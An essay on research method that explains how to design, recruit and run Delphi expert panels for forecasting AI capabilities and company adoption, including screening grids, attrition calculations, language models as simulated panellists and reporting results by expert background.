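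Even a panel of 272 can lack the relevant business knowledge. The panellists also rated how vulnerable 14 economic sectors are to each risk, and they agreed closely that hotels and restaurants are among the least vulnerable. The panel included corporate risk specialists, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* mentions financial services in particular. But the entry requirements covered experience with AI and its risks, not knowledge of the hotel business. The close agreement may reflect a general impression that hotels use little AI.

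### Separate panels

Separate panels prevent a large group from outvoting a small one, and they show whether people with different backgrounds disagree. The main drawback is recruitment, because each panel has to be big enough on its own. Groeneveld, Vennekens and colleagues (2019), in *Non-cognitive abilities of exceptional software engineers*, invited 146 people to fill three panels with 36 members in total. The technical panel had 14 members, such as developers and software architects, and the business panel had 12, including development managers, HR managers and analysts. Filling the academic panel's 10 places took 80 invitations. The researchers checked candidates' blogs, CVs, social media and papers, and avoided inviting more than four people from one company or university.

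The study is about software developers, not AI, but it is a rare example of technical and business panels answering the same question. Its three panels, made up of technical experts, business experts and academics, jointly listed 55 non-technical abilities that developers need. Each panel then separately chose and ranked the most important ones. The top-ranked ability was systematically checking assumptions for the technical experts, working together towards a shared goal for the business experts, and understanding and engaging with the people involved in a project for the academics. Communication skills made up 37 per cent of the weight in the academics' ranking but 5 per cent in the business experts'.

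The procedure probably exaggerated these differences. Groeneveld and colleagues measured agreement within each panel with Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if everyone gives the same ranking and averages 1/*m* if *m* people rank at random, or about 0.11 for a panel of nine. In the first ranking round the technical, business and academic panels scored 0.16, 0.12 and 0.16, barely better than chance. The researchers then rearranged each panel's list by average rank, summarised the reasons, and asked for a new ranking. The scores rose to 0.74, 0.80 and 0.58.

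So the panels began with almost no internal agreement, and most of the agreement appeared after they received different lists. Panellists who left the rearranged list unchanged would have agreed perfectly with others on their panel who did the same. If the researchers had divided 27 developers into three panels at random, each panel might well have settled on its own ranking in the same way. Panellists' answers before any feedback are better evidence of a real difference. For example, six of the nine academics in the selection round counted engaging with the people involved among the most important abilities, but it did not reach the final list of either other panel.

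Sudarshan and Seeber divided their experts into three panels by business function, not by background. Each panel included both practitioners and researchers, who received a common summary. The researchers had published at least two papers on applications of AI, and the practitioners had worked with AI tools for at least two years. Of the 58 people invited, 18 answered the first questionnaire and 16 finished, half of them practitioners.

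Sudarshan and Seeber conclude that researchers and practitioners see AI adoption differently, and that this may bias academic work on the subject. Their main evidence is that agreement was usually higher within each background than on the panel as a whole. But *W*, the measure of agreement, tends to be higher in smaller groups even when the rankings are random, at about 0.17 for six people, 0.33 for three and 0.5 for two. In the organisational management panel's first ranking of success factors, *W* was 0.20 for the whole panel, 0.44 for the practitioners and 0.65 for the researchers. Much of that gap would appear even if the two backgrounds had identical views. The questions also differed, since practitioners described their own workplaces and researchers described what their research had found.

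The written comments are more convincing. One practitioner wrote that trust is "a huge factor in research but not in industry", while a researcher had expected it to come first. On the panel for marketing, finance and human resources, researchers initially ranked lack of trust as the second most important reason for failure, and practitioners ranked it ninth. After both groups had seen the panel's average ranks, the researchers moved it to tenth and the practitioners to eighth. Reporting only the final ranking would have hidden the disagreement, which is a good reason to keep the panels separate, or at least to save the first answers, when studying how the backgrounds differ.

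Dividing business experts by function may also be worthwhile. Seven failure factors appeared on all three of Sudarshan and Seeber's panels, and the organisational management panel's rankings of them were almost uncorrelated (0.002) with those from marketing, finance and human resources. Seven factors and a handful of people are too few to establish much, but a head of HR and an operations director might well have different reasons for rejecting the same product.

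### Sequential panels

With sequential panels, the technical experts complete their forecast first. The business experts then receive a description of what the systems are expected to do, with an error rate, a price and a date, and forecast what companies will do with them. This design suits questions about whether people will adopt a technology that does not exist yet, since a single panel would leave managers guessing about the technology or engineers guessing about customers.

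Volkmar and colleagues did something similar after their Delphi study. They recruited 204 marketing managers through a business school's alumni panel and kept the 101 who managed at least one other manager and rated their own experience with AI at 3 or more out of 7. As a "reality check", these managers rated all 52 of the experts' statements. Most of the statements concerned management and ethics, and none gave dates for AI capabilities. The study is therefore a precedent only for passing results from one group to another, not for the whole design.

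Two details of that survey would be worth changing for sequential panels. The managers knew that the statements came from experts and thought leaders, which may have made them more inclined to agree, so the questionnaire should not ask whether the technical forecast is right. The requirement for AI experience is also doubtful, because the technical panel supplies that knowledge. Managers who know little about AI also decide whether their companies buy it, and leaving them out could easily make adoption look faster than it will be.

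The weakness is that an error in the technical forecast carries over into the business forecast. This is a serious problem with AI, because one of the LEAP panel's forecasts for 2030 came true within weeks of the survey closing. The researcher can limit the damage by asking the business panel for a forecast under each of several possible arrival dates. In the invented example below, the question is what share of large insurers will let AI settle ordinary claims by the end of 2030.

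| When systems meet the agreed standard | Technical panel's probability | Share of insurers using them by the end of 2030, according to the business panel |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2027 | 30% | 50% |
| In 2028 or 2029 | 40% | 20% |
| Later | 30% | 0% |

The expected share is 0.3 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 23 per cent. If a product that meets the standard goes on sale in 2027, the researcher can update the forecast to 50 per cent without questioning anybody again. A business panel given only the most likely date, 2028 or 2029, would have forecast 20 per cent, and the researcher would have had no basis for updating that figure.

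Sequential panels also take the longest. The MIT and Queensland researchers completed three rounds in three months, but Sudarshan and Seeber needed ten months for three rounds with 16 people. Two panels in a row could take from six months to well over a year, and longer if the business experts first describe the work and then find that the technical experts misunderstood it. Sarma and colleagues mention Real-Time AI Delphi, in which generative AI models help the panel reach consensus, as a possible way to save time. Limiting each panel to two rounds would be simpler but would allow less discussion.

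### Whether a varied panel is more accurate

The common argument for a varied panel, that different people make different mistakes, holds only under certain conditions. Suppose three managers expect 10, 15 and 20 per cent of insurers to adopt a system, and three engineers expect 40, 45 and 50 per cent. The managers' average is 15 per cent, the engineers' is 45 and the average of all six is 30. Which average is most accurate depends on the share of insurers that actually adopt the system.

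| Actual share | Error of the managers' average | Error of the engineers' average | Error of the mixed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 points too low | 15 points too high | None |
| 15% | None | 30 points too high | 15 points too high |
| 60% | 45 points too low | 15 points too low | 30 points too low |

Mixing the groups gives a perfect forecast in the first case, but in the other two it is worse than asking the better-informed group alone. In general, when two groups have equal weight, adding the less accurate group helps only if it errs in the opposite direction and its error is less than three times the other group's.

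This follows from an exact formula that the social scientist Scott Page calls the diversity prediction theorem. The squared error of a panel's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their answers. Variety therefore reduces the panel's error only to the extent that it does not make the individual members less accurate. In the second case, the average squared error of the six people is about 467 and the variance is about 242, which leaves 225, the square of the mixed panel's 15-point error. The variance was just as large in the first case, but there it equalled the average squared error, so the panel's average had no error. The formula applies to averages, not medians, although the median of all six answers in this example is also 30.

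For capability questions, there is little reason to expect that mixing backgrounds will cancel out errors, since the different groups on the LEAP panel were mostly too cautious in much the same way. Adding managers who are even more cautious would make the forecast worse. The case for mixing is stronger for adoption questions, because engineers may underestimate the obstacles inside companies and managers may exaggerate them, although it's also possible that the managers are right.

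Delphi studies have compared other kinds of panellist. *Is diversity in Delphi panelist groups useful?* (Hussler, Muller and Rondé, 2011) compared experts with lay people on the future of nuclear energy in France. *Assessing Delphi panel composition for strategic foresight* (Förster and von der Gracht, 2014) compared panellists from inside and outside a company. Neither comparison is quite the same as one between engineers and managers, who are both experts but know different parts of the subject. The comparison of insiders and outsiders is relevant to a company that wants to forecast its own use of AI, because its staff know the budget and the old software, while outsiders are less likely to share the firm's assumptions.

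*Surface- and deep-level diversity in panel selection* (2014), by Spickermann, Zimmermann and von der Gracht, distinguishes diversity in easily observed characteristics, such as age or profession, from diversity in attitudes and values. An engineer and a marketing director who read the same newsletters and are equally excited about AI differ only on the surface, and may well make the same errors. Two engineers who disagree about whether larger models will keep improving could add more real variety to a panel.

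Besides any gain in accuracy, a varied panel will usually name more obstacles, risks and uses than a uniform one. Bad suggestions do little harm in a list because the panel can reject them later. In policy studies, people may also refuse to accept a result if their group had no part in it. A uniform panel can discuss a subject in more depth because members don't have to explain details to each other, and their disagreements are more likely to be about the question itself. This advantage may be smaller than it seems, since the OECD's computer scientists often understood the task differently despite their common background.

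### Matching the design to the question

Many studies contain several of the question types below and will need more than one design. A researcher who can run only one panel can still recruit people from both backgrounds, direct each question to those who know the subject, and keep the two groups' first answers separate.

| Type of question | Design | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| When will AI systems be able to do a defined task to an agreed standard? | Technical panel, with a task description from people who do the work | Panellists from the wrong specialism |
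| How many companies will use a capability that already exists? | Business panel, divided by function or sector if there are enough people | Panellists with an interest in the answer |
| What do managers expect or intend to do about AI? | Business panel | Readers who take expectations as evidence of capability |
| How many companies will use a capability that does not exist yet? | Sequential panels, with several possible arrival dates | Time, and errors in the technical forecast |
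| Which uses, obstacles or risks should a company consider? | Mixed panel | Too few people from one background |
| Which policies would be desirable, and which are likely? | Mixed panel with similar numbers from each affected group | A "consensus" that depends on who accepted the invitation |
| Do technical and business experts disagree, and why? | Separate panels, compared before they receive any feedback | Differences that the feedback itself creates |
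| How do many specialised subjects compare, when nobody knows them all? | Mixed panel whose members answer only what they know | Self-ratings, and subjects that nobody on the panel knows |

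## Finding and screening panellists when few know both fields

Okoli and Pawlowski (2004) write in *The Delphi Method as a Research Tool* that choosing the experts is perhaps the most important part of a Delphi study and the most neglected. They set out a five-step recruitment procedure, using a planned study of e-commerce in sub-Saharan Africa as the example. Because they wrote the paper as a research proposal, it explains in detail how to recruit a panel but doesn't show how well the recruitment worked.

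### The nomination worksheet

In the first step, the research team lists kinds of expert without naming anybody. Okoli and Pawlowski do this on a "Knowledge Resource Nomination Worksheet", which has columns for disciplines or skills, organisations, and publications. Leaving out names at this stage makes it less likely that the team will overlook a whole class of experts because nobody on the team knows one. For a study of AI in insurance claims, the worksheet might look like this:

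| Background | Disciplines or skills | Organisations | Publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Document processing, AI agents, testing of AI systems | AI companies, makers of claims software, universities, government testing institutes | Machine-learning conference papers, test reports |
| Business | Claims handling, fraud investigation, insurance law, purchasing | Insurers, brokers, regulators, unions, consultancies | Trade magazines, regulators' reports, programmes of industry conferences |

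In the second step, the team fills in names, starting with its own contacts and then working through each column to find others. Okoli and Pawlowski planned to find academics through their papers and practitioners through the national chapters of the Internet Society. A study of insurance claims needs a similar mix of sources, because a claims manager who has never published won't appear in a literature search but may well belong to a professional association.

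In the third step, the team contacts these people and asks them for more names and for details of their own qualifications, but does not invite them yet. Okoli and Pawlowski expected to have about 200 names by the end of this step. They also planned to record who had nominated whom. This is worth copying in a study of AI because if 30 of the 40 technical names came from two researchers at the same laboratory, the list would mostly consist of people in that laboratory's circle. Beiderbeck and colleagues collected nominations more informally, by asking for names at the end of each interview they held to prepare their questionnaire.

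The fourth step is to divide the names into one list per background and rank them by qualification. Someone with several roles can be on more than one list. Each team member ranks the people on each list alone, with ties allowed, and the team then reconciles the rankings. The team invites people in order of rank until each panel is full. Okoli and Pawlowski recommend 10 to 18 people per panel and aim for 18, to allow for dropouts. They also wanted at least half of each panel to have worked in the region. A study of AI in companies could reserve half of the business places for people whose employers do not sell AI.

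The invitation should say how much work is involved. In the e-commerce example, panellists would answer up to six questionnaires of 15 minutes each over one to three months, with three days to return each one. They would get the first on the day they agreed to take part. Okoli and Pawlowski think busy experts may accept because they would belong to a select group, learn from the others and become more visible in their field. Visibility conflicts with anonymity while the study is running, but the researcher can offer to list the panellists in the final report.

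### Ways of deciding who is an expert

Ranking the names requires a way to measure expertise. SIBE's *How experts become experts* (2020) announces a review of ways to identify experts, by Stefanie Mauksch, Heiko von der Gracht and Theodore Gordon, and notes that it is often unclear how people came to be considered experts or what criteria researchers used to choose them. Common criteria include publications, job titles, years of experience, recommendations and test results. All of these can be misleading, some more than usual in AI.

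If organisers find panellists through their publications, another researcher can repeat the search. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* describes a Delphi study on how to report Delphi studies. The organisers searched a database of 7,044 Delphi studies and picked out the 863 people who had published at least five. In AI, the same rule would miss many engineers at companies that keep their methods secret. It would also favour people who published a lot on older techniques, unless the organisers counted only papers from the last two or three years and read enough of them to see what they were about.

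Job titles are easy to check, but a "head of AI" may build models, buy software from others or organise staff training. There is also some evidence from another field that titles don't predict accuracy. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people answered questions about natural resource management. Accuracy did not clearly differ between professors or doctors and people without those titles, between government and university staff, or between people recruited through professional networks, conferences, advertisements or other participants. Some of these groups had only five to seven members, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. However, the 54 people with at least one publication or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 without, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

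Years of experience are a particularly poor measure of technical knowledge of AI. Mueller, Thoring and colleagues suggest in *Crafting Future Scenarios with the Help of AI* that members of a Delphi panel should have worked in their field for at least ten years, a threshold based on research by the psychologist Anders Ericsson. Nobody has ten years' experience of building agents on large language models, so this rule would select people who learned on earlier systems and may not have kept up. It makes more sense to ask technical candidates what they have built or tested in the past two years. Knowledge of claims handling goes out of date more slowly, so ten years in that job is still a reasonable qualification for a business expert.

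Even in established professions, long experience does not guarantee good judgement. *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* reports that people with a relevant formal qualification judged 85 per cent of cases correctly, against 73.1 per cent for those with little work experience. Participants' qualifications and confidence in their own diagnoses had a significant effect on accuracy, but length of experience did not. The study tested diagnosis, not forecasting. AI also has no equally well-established qualification to use in place of experience, and a certificate in AI may represent two years of study or one weekend.

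The nomination worksheet relies on recommendations from other experts, and there is good evidence on how far to trust them. For *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) held six workshops with 123 experts in medicine, ecology, biosecurity and related subjects. Participants rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do on factual questions in their field, then answered five to ten of them. They largely agreed on who the best experts were. The correlation between self-ratings and colleagues' ratings was 0.85, and the two were closely related even in workshops where most participants had just met and each person had introduced themselves for about a minute.

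The ratings were much less useful for predicting who would be right. Across the six workshops, the correlation between colleagues' ratings and errors ranged from −0.39 to 0.22 before discussion and from −0.47 to 0.12 afterwards, where a negative number means that more highly rated people were closer to the truth. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but nine of the twelve were negative, and with 13 to 25 people per workshop, only a strong relationship would have been significant. So reputation may be a weak guide to accuracy, but it is probably of some use. In nearly every workshop, the average of the group's answers after discussion was about as accurate as the initial answers of its most highly regarded member, or more accurate.

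Tests measure performance directly, so the researcher doesn't have to rely on reputation. The researcher can ask candidates seed questions, whose answers the researcher knows or soon will, such as how a leading model scored on a recent test of document reading. However, candidates can look up the answer or ask a chatbot, and someone who gets it right may only follow the news. Questions about events in the next two months are harder to cheat on, but they delay recruitment, and prominent experts may not want to take a test before helping with a study. For most studies, a ten-minute call is more practical. The researcher can ask for a recent example of a system failing and the cause, which a candidate who has tested such systems can describe.

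The findings of Burgman and colleagues are a reason to change the fourth step of the worksheet. If status predicts accuracy so weakly, there is little point in ranking one candidate seventh and another twelfth. The researcher can instead set a minimum standard, treat everyone who meets it as equal, and choose among them for variety of employer, specialism and opinion.

The highest-ranked candidates may decline. The University of Mannheim's *New Publication by Christoph Steinert and Andrea Ruggeri* summarises a study of which scholars take part in expert surveys. Those who knew more about the subject were more likely to participate, but women and highly cited scholars were under-represented. The researcher should therefore compare those who accepted with those who declined, at least by background, sex and type of employer.

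### A two-way screening grid

A screening grid applies one minimum standard for technical knowledge and another for business knowledge, and records for each candidate whether they meet each one. The standards depend on the subject. For the insurance study they might be:

- **Technical:** in the past two years, the candidate has built, trained, tested or researched AI systems that read documents or carry out office tasks, and can describe a failure from this work.
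- **Business:** for at least three of the past ten years, the candidate has managed, carried out, advised on or studied claims handling, and can describe a decision to adopt or reject a new system for it.

Suppose there are three candidates. The first is a research engineer who tests document-reading agents at an AI company and has never worked with an insurer. The second has been claims director at an insurer for 18 years, uses a chatbot every day and has taken a two-day AI course. The third is head of AI at a different insurer, where she spent four years in claims. Last year she designed a trial of a new system on 5,000 old claims, classified its mistakes herself and advised the board not to buy it.

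| | Meets the business standard | Does not meet the business standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Meets the technical standard** | Expert in both fields: the head of AI | Technical expert: the research engineer |
| **Does not meet the technical standard** | Business expert: the claims director | Not invited |

The head of AI qualifies as a technical expert because she tested the system. If the supplier had run the trial and she had only read its report, she would be a business expert, even with the same job title. The claims director uses AI more than many engineers do, but using a chatbot doesn't meet this technical standard. If the researcher thinks it should, they can change the rule, but only before anyone sees the list of names. Two members of the team should screen each candidate separately, because people may interpret phrases like "carry out office tasks" differently.

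The grid records technical and business knowledge separately, whereas a points system adds them together. If candidates can score up to ten points for each background and need ten in total, the claims director qualifies with ten for business and none for technical knowledge. *Indicators for palliative care integration in primary health care* describes a similar concern in a Delphi study of health care. The organisers developed a measure that sorted panellists into strategic and operational profiles without letting differences in seniority obscure the distinction. They used it to check whether the panel's consensus depended on the profile, not to exclude anybody. The grid allows the same check because it gives the researcher a label for each panellist before the first round. It cannot show whether a claims director knows the answer to a particular question, so researchers usually ask panellists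 to rate their own knowledge.

### Why experts in both fields are few

The top left cell of the grid, for experts in both fields, will usually have the fewest people. Each field takes years to learn, and engineers who move into management tend to stop building things, so after a few years they no longer meet a technical standard based on recent work. Both kinds of knowledge must also be relevant to the study's question. For example, a robotics researcher with a business degree is not an expert in both fields for a study of insurance claims.

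People who know both fields are worth looking for because they can recognise when an engineer has misunderstood the job or a manager has misunderstood the technology. According to RAND's guide to Delphi panels, Olaf Helmer, one of the method's creators, doubted that "extreme specialists" made the best panellists and preferred people with broad expertise who could see the bigger picture.

But a panel made up only of experts in both fields has problems too. They are likely to know each other, speak at the same conferences and read the same reports, so they may share the same errors. In a circle of 30 people, panellists can probably guess who wrote an anonymous comment about a trial at a large Dutch insurer. Many also earn their living by selling AI to companies or advising on it, and would benefit from a forecast of rapid adoption. Those who work inside companies may have seen unreleased products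 or failed trials that they can't discuss, so they can give the other panellists a date but not the reason for it, which is the most useful part of the answer.

AI experts have little time, and other researchers want it too. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Ross Gruetzemacher and his colleagues advise people without experience of questioning experts not to practise on AI experts. They argue that the group is so small that tiring it out could harm future forecasts, and suggest trying out methods on doctoral students first.

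### How many names a study needs

Gruetzemacher and colleagues had a similar shortage in their own Delphi study of AI forecasting research. Of the 32 people they invited, 15 answered the first questionnaire and 12 the second. The organisers could not tell why many of the 12 left questions blank, which meant some results depended on even fewer people. They thought the small field and the limited response had probably biased the panel, and they found some evidence that practitioners were over-represented compared with researchers.

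This study had two rounds. A researcher who wants 12 such experts to finish three rounds, and expects to lose 15 per cent of the panel after each of the first two, needs about 17 people in the first round (12 ÷ 0.85² ≈ 16.6). If 15 of every 32 people invited take part, as they did here, the researcher needs to invite about 36 (16.6 ÷ 0.469 ≈ 35.4).

Both rates can easily be worse. Gruetzemacher and colleagues lost 20 per cent of their panellists between rounds, and *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (Speed and Metwally, 2025) mentions studies that lost more than 90 per cent. Beiderbeck and colleagues had a response rate of 16.2 per cent for their football study, and they recommend planning for 10 per cent. When they approached 21 people for preparatory interviews, partly through personal contacts, 71 per cent agreed. The table shows how many names a researcher needs for 12 people to finish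 three rounds.

| Share of those invited who take part | 15% lost between rounds | 20% lost between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 47% | 36 | 40 |
| 16.2% | 103 | 116 |
| 10% | 167 | 188 |

These are averages, so a researcher with 36 names has only about a 60 per cent chance of getting 12 or more panellists, if each person decides independently. A 90 per cent chance requires nearly 50 names. If the worksheet produces only 12 experts in both fields, about four will finish even at the best rates in the table. Four people are too few for a panel of their own, but they can be very useful on a larger one, where engineers and managers read their reasons.

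### Briefings and job descriptions

The simplest substitute for technical knowledge is a briefing. Researchers often send panellists a summary of the evidence, and RAND's guide describes a health-care version of Delphi that requires one before the first round. A briefing for claims managers might describe what current systems can do with a claims file, what they cost, how often they fail and what kinds of mistake they make, with the date of each figure. It should leave out other people's forecasts, because panellists might copy them. Beiderbeck and colleagues gave panellists two arguments for and two against each statement to encourage them to think about both sides.

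A briefing can improve answers, as Dalkey and colleagues found when they gave people a relevant fact, but everybody who reads it will share its errors. The LEAP panel's forecasts of AI use at work started from a baseline that may have been only half the true figure. A briefing on AI also goes out of date quickly, so the researcher needs to recheck it before each round. And because it covers only the present, managers can't learn from it whether researchers will have fixed a particular weakness by 2029. Briefings are therefore more useful for adoption questions, where managers mainly need to understand what they are being offered.

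Technical experts need a description of the job. A good one lists the tasks, the hours each takes, the exceptions and who checks the work, and includes some real files with the names removed. Someone who does the job should correct it, because official procedures tend to omit things like phoning a garage to ask why a repair costs twice the estimate. This description is probably a better substitute for experience than the managers' briefing. The job already exists, so a claims handler can describe most of it in a few pages, but managers lack a feel for where research is going, and that is hard to write down.

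### Pairs who answer together

A researcher could also pair an engineer with a manager. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, average accuracy improved every time after participants had discussed what the questions meant and seen each other's answers. A pair could discuss each question this way, and the engineer could ask about the garage as they talked. But those workshops had 13 or more people who mostly shared a field, so they are only indirect evidence for pairs.

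Pairs also bring back the problem that anonymity is meant to solve, since a junior engineer may defer to a claims director. To reduce this, each member can privately write down an estimate before and after they talk. Keeping pairs together is harder. If each person has an 85 per cent chance of staying on after a round, the chance that both members of a pair stay is only 72 per cent. At that rate, the researcher has to start with 23 pairs, or 46 people, for 12 complete pairs to finish three rounds. These people are easier to find because each needs to know only one field, but 46 is still a lot of people to schedule for conversations.

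### Language models in place of missing experts

Several researchers have asked language models to play experts. Mueller and colleagues used a 2021 Delphi study in which 20 experts rated 23 scenarios for the office of the future from −2 (very unlikely) to +2 (very likely). In early 2023 they had ChatGPT-4 rate the same scenarios 20 times, each time in the role of someone with one panellist's expertise. The model's average ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.64 and were on the same side of zero for 18 of the 23 scenarios.

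The simulated experts agreed with each other far more than the real ones did. The standard deviation of their ratings averaged 0.47 per scenario, compared with 1.13 for the humans, and the simulated experts' average ratings were further from zero. Mueller and colleagues also tried to imitate individual panellists by giving the model their names and telling it to draw on their publications. They concluded that a model can add perspectives to a panel but cannot replace individual experts. The scenarios were set 10 to 15 years ahead, so the comparison shows how closely the model resembled the panel, not whether either was right.

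The low spread could distort a Delphi study's result. If a researcher adds 20 simulated experts to 20 real ones, and both groups have the same average, the standard deviation falls from 1.13 to about 0.87 with the figures above. The panel then appears closer to consensus, although no human has changed their mind.

Speed and Metwally report much closer agreement. They gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the questions from six published expert consensus documents on health and told it to use only public evidence from before each document. It reproduced 95 per cent of the conclusions. However, the model may have learned some of these conclusions in training, and the instruction couldn't remove them. In a fairer test, a new panel of six clinicians rated 20 statements about insomnia, and the model's answers matched the direction of 95 per cent of theirs. Its reasons lacked the practical detail that the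 clinicians drew from experience.

Speed and Metwally did this work at Google, which makes the model, but the result is plausible. The model could summarise the large published literature on insomnia. But a missing business expert would have contributed an insurer's reasons for abandoning a trial, which are mostly unpublished. The study also included no forecasts.

*An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (Bertolotti and Mari, 2025) used no human panellists. GPT-4o mini acted as both the organiser and the experts, who differed only in the nationality, education, experience and specialism randomly assigned to them in the instructions. Over five rounds on the future of generative AI, its answers emphasised geopolitical tension, economic inequality and regulation. Bertolotti and Mari ran the study three times to check whether the results were similar, but repeating it with the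 same model can only show that the model is consistent. They acknowledge that the model has biases and lacks information about events after its training.

A current model would probably give better answers than the outdated ones in these studies, but it still wouldn't be an independent expert. If one model plays twenty roles, all twenty draw on the same training and share its errors. The model was probably also trained on what the human panellists have published, in which case adding its answer counts their opinions twice. It also lacks practical experience, such as having to explain a rejected claim to a customer or a failed trial to a board.

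The researcher can still use a model before the first round to find obstacles missing from the questionnaire or questions that two readers might understand differently. If the researcher also wants the model's forecasts, they should appear separately from the panel's median, with the model's name and the date. The researcher should also ask panellists whether they used a model. If half of them put the questions to the same chatbot, the panel contains fewer independent opinions than members.

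## Running the rounds and reporting the results by background

The researcher knows from the screening grid which panellists are technical experts and which are business experts. But if all the answers go into one list and the panel gets back one median, nobody can later separate the two groups' answers. Panellists should stay anonymous to each other, but the researcher needs to store every answer with the panellist's code and background.

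### Who answers which question

The simplest way to keep the two kinds of knowledge apart is to send capability questions only to technical experts and adoption questions only to business experts. Rowe and Wright describe a 1971 experiment that supports this. Jolson and Rossow asked two panels, one of computing company staff and one of naval personnel, to estimate figures from an almanac. Over the rounds, the panels became more accurate on questions from their own field and less accurate on others. Rowe and Wright call the evidence slight, and estimating known figures is not forecasting. But the result suggests that a second round can make guesses worse on questions outside a panel's field.

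Dividing the questions also shortens the questionnaire. In a study with ten questions of each kind, panellists answer ten instead of twenty and have more time to explain their answers. But the researcher never learns how much the engineers and managers disagree, or that the managers would have rejected the description of their own job. A good compromise is to show everyone all the questions and invite comments on any of them, but to ask for numbers only from those who know the subject.

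If the researcher wants to compare the two backgrounds, every panelist can answer every question. The researcher should then write down before the first round whose answers will make up the forecast, because it is tempting to decide this after seeing which group gave the more striking number. Panelists with expertise in both fields can answer both the technical and the business questions. If there are only one or two of them, the researcher should also decide in advance which group to count them in.

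### "Don't know", "never" and reasons

Background is only a rough guide to what somebody knows. A roboticist, for example, is a technical expert but may never have tested a system that reads invoices. Each question therefore needs a "don't know" option. It helps to let panellists say whether they chose it because the subject is outside their field, because the question is unclear, or because they know something they can't disclose, which is very different from ignorance.

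"Don't know" is also different from "never". In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked researchers in 2012 and 2013 by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 or tick "never". For the 90 per cent chance, 28 of the 170 responses were "never", and Müller and Bostrom left these out of the averages, so the published median of 2075 describes only the people who gave a date. A researcher can keep "never" in a median by placing it after the latest date, but has to leave out "don't know", because it has no place in the order, and report how many people chose it.

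Panelists should give a reason for every number, even if it is only a sentence. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared later rounds in which participants either answered again without feedback, saw the group's average, or saw other people's reasons without an average. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts, but their changes tended to be in the right direction, and their accuracy improved most. An earlier RAND experiment found no gain from passing on reasons, but its participants were students answering almanac questions, and only those with unusual answers had to give reasons, so there may have been few useful reasons to share.

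A useful prompt is "What have you seen or done that makes you think so?" An engineer can describe a test, or a controller last month's accounts. If a panellist can cite only a news story, the others can take that into account. Beiderbeck and colleagues provided separate fields for arguments for and against each statement, but left out the text fields for less important ratings to keep the survey to a reasonable length.

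### Feedback for each group

In most Delphi studies, panellists receive one common summary. When the panel has two backgrounds, it is better to show them each group's median, interquartile range, number of respondents and main arguments. After a Delphi study on the artificial heart in the early 1970s, Derian and Morize recommended analysing subgroups because research specialists, clinicians and surgeons saw the project differently.

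Müller and Bostrom's survey was not a Delphi study and had no feedback, but it shows how much variation between groups a common figure can obscure. They invited four groups and also asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of reaching the human level.

| Group | Invited | Responses | Median year for a 50% chance of the human level | Median chance of surpassing humans within 30 years after that |
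|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 72 | 2040 | 90% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 2048 | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2050 | 55% |
| Most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29 | 2050 | 50% |
| All | 549 | 170 | 2040 | 75% |

The overall median of 2040 matches that of the first group in the table, although the other three groups' medians were eight to ten years later. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence made up 20 per cent of those invited but 42 per cent of the responses. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted those conferences, which probably raised the response rate. Readers can see this only because the paper reports the results by group.

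Labelling the feedback by background may lead business experts to copy the engineers' median for capability, much as participants in the false-feedback experiments followed an invented result. This does little harm if the researcher has already decided not to use the business experts' capability answers in the forecast. It does more harm if managers also defer to engineers on adoption because they assume that engineers know better about anything involving AI. The questionnaire can reduce this risk by stating which group the researcher chose for its knowledge of each question. Labels should also be broad enough to protect anonymity, such as "business expert" rather than "insurance lawyer", which might identify a panellist.

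### Self-ratings

A study that covers two fields needs a separate self-rating of expertise for each. Müller and Bostrom had respondents rate their expertise from 0 to 9 "concerning the above questions" and again "concerning technical work in artificial intelligence". The mean ratings were 5.85 and 6.26. They did not report whether people with higher ratings forecast different dates. The survey is now of historical interest, but its paired ratings are easy to adapt. Panellists in the controller study could rate their knowledge of AI systems that process documents and, separately, of how finance departments work.

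A more recent survey, *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), asked 67 people whether computers could become capable of subjective experience. It also asked them to assess their own expertise in several fields, and four chose "no specific expertise", so at least a few people will admit this when the form lets them. Self-ratings are easier to compare if each number has a description. For capability, 1 could mean "I have read about such systems", 3 "I have used one at work" and 5 "I have built or tested one in the past year".

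RAND found mixed evidence for giving more weight to panellists who rate themselves as more knowledgeable. In *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964) computed a consensus from panellists' ratings of their own competence. Later in the 1960s, RAND researchers found that the people who rated themselves highest were no more accurate as a subgroup than the whole group. But in RAND's *The Delphi Method, III*, Dalkey, Brown and Cochran found that higher self-ratings went with better group performance.

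*Group Judgment Technology*, a research plan for a project led by Dalkey, later summarized this work. The correlation between self-rated competence on a question and accuracy was small but statistically significant. Even so, the plan lists selecting subgroups by self-rating among the changes that improved estimates much more than replacing meetings with anonymous feedback had. This is possible because averaging over a subgroup makes a weak signal about each person more useful.

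Brockhoff, in *The Performance of Forecasting Groups in Computer Dialogue and Face-to-face Discussion*, gives two reasons to be cautious about Dalkey, Brown and Cochran's results. The questions asked for known facts, and participants could compare all of them before rating themselves. People who see twenty questions together can tell which ones they know best, a comparison they can't make when they see the questions one at a time. A Delphi researcher can easily copy this part of the experiment by showing the whole questionnaire before asking for any ratings.

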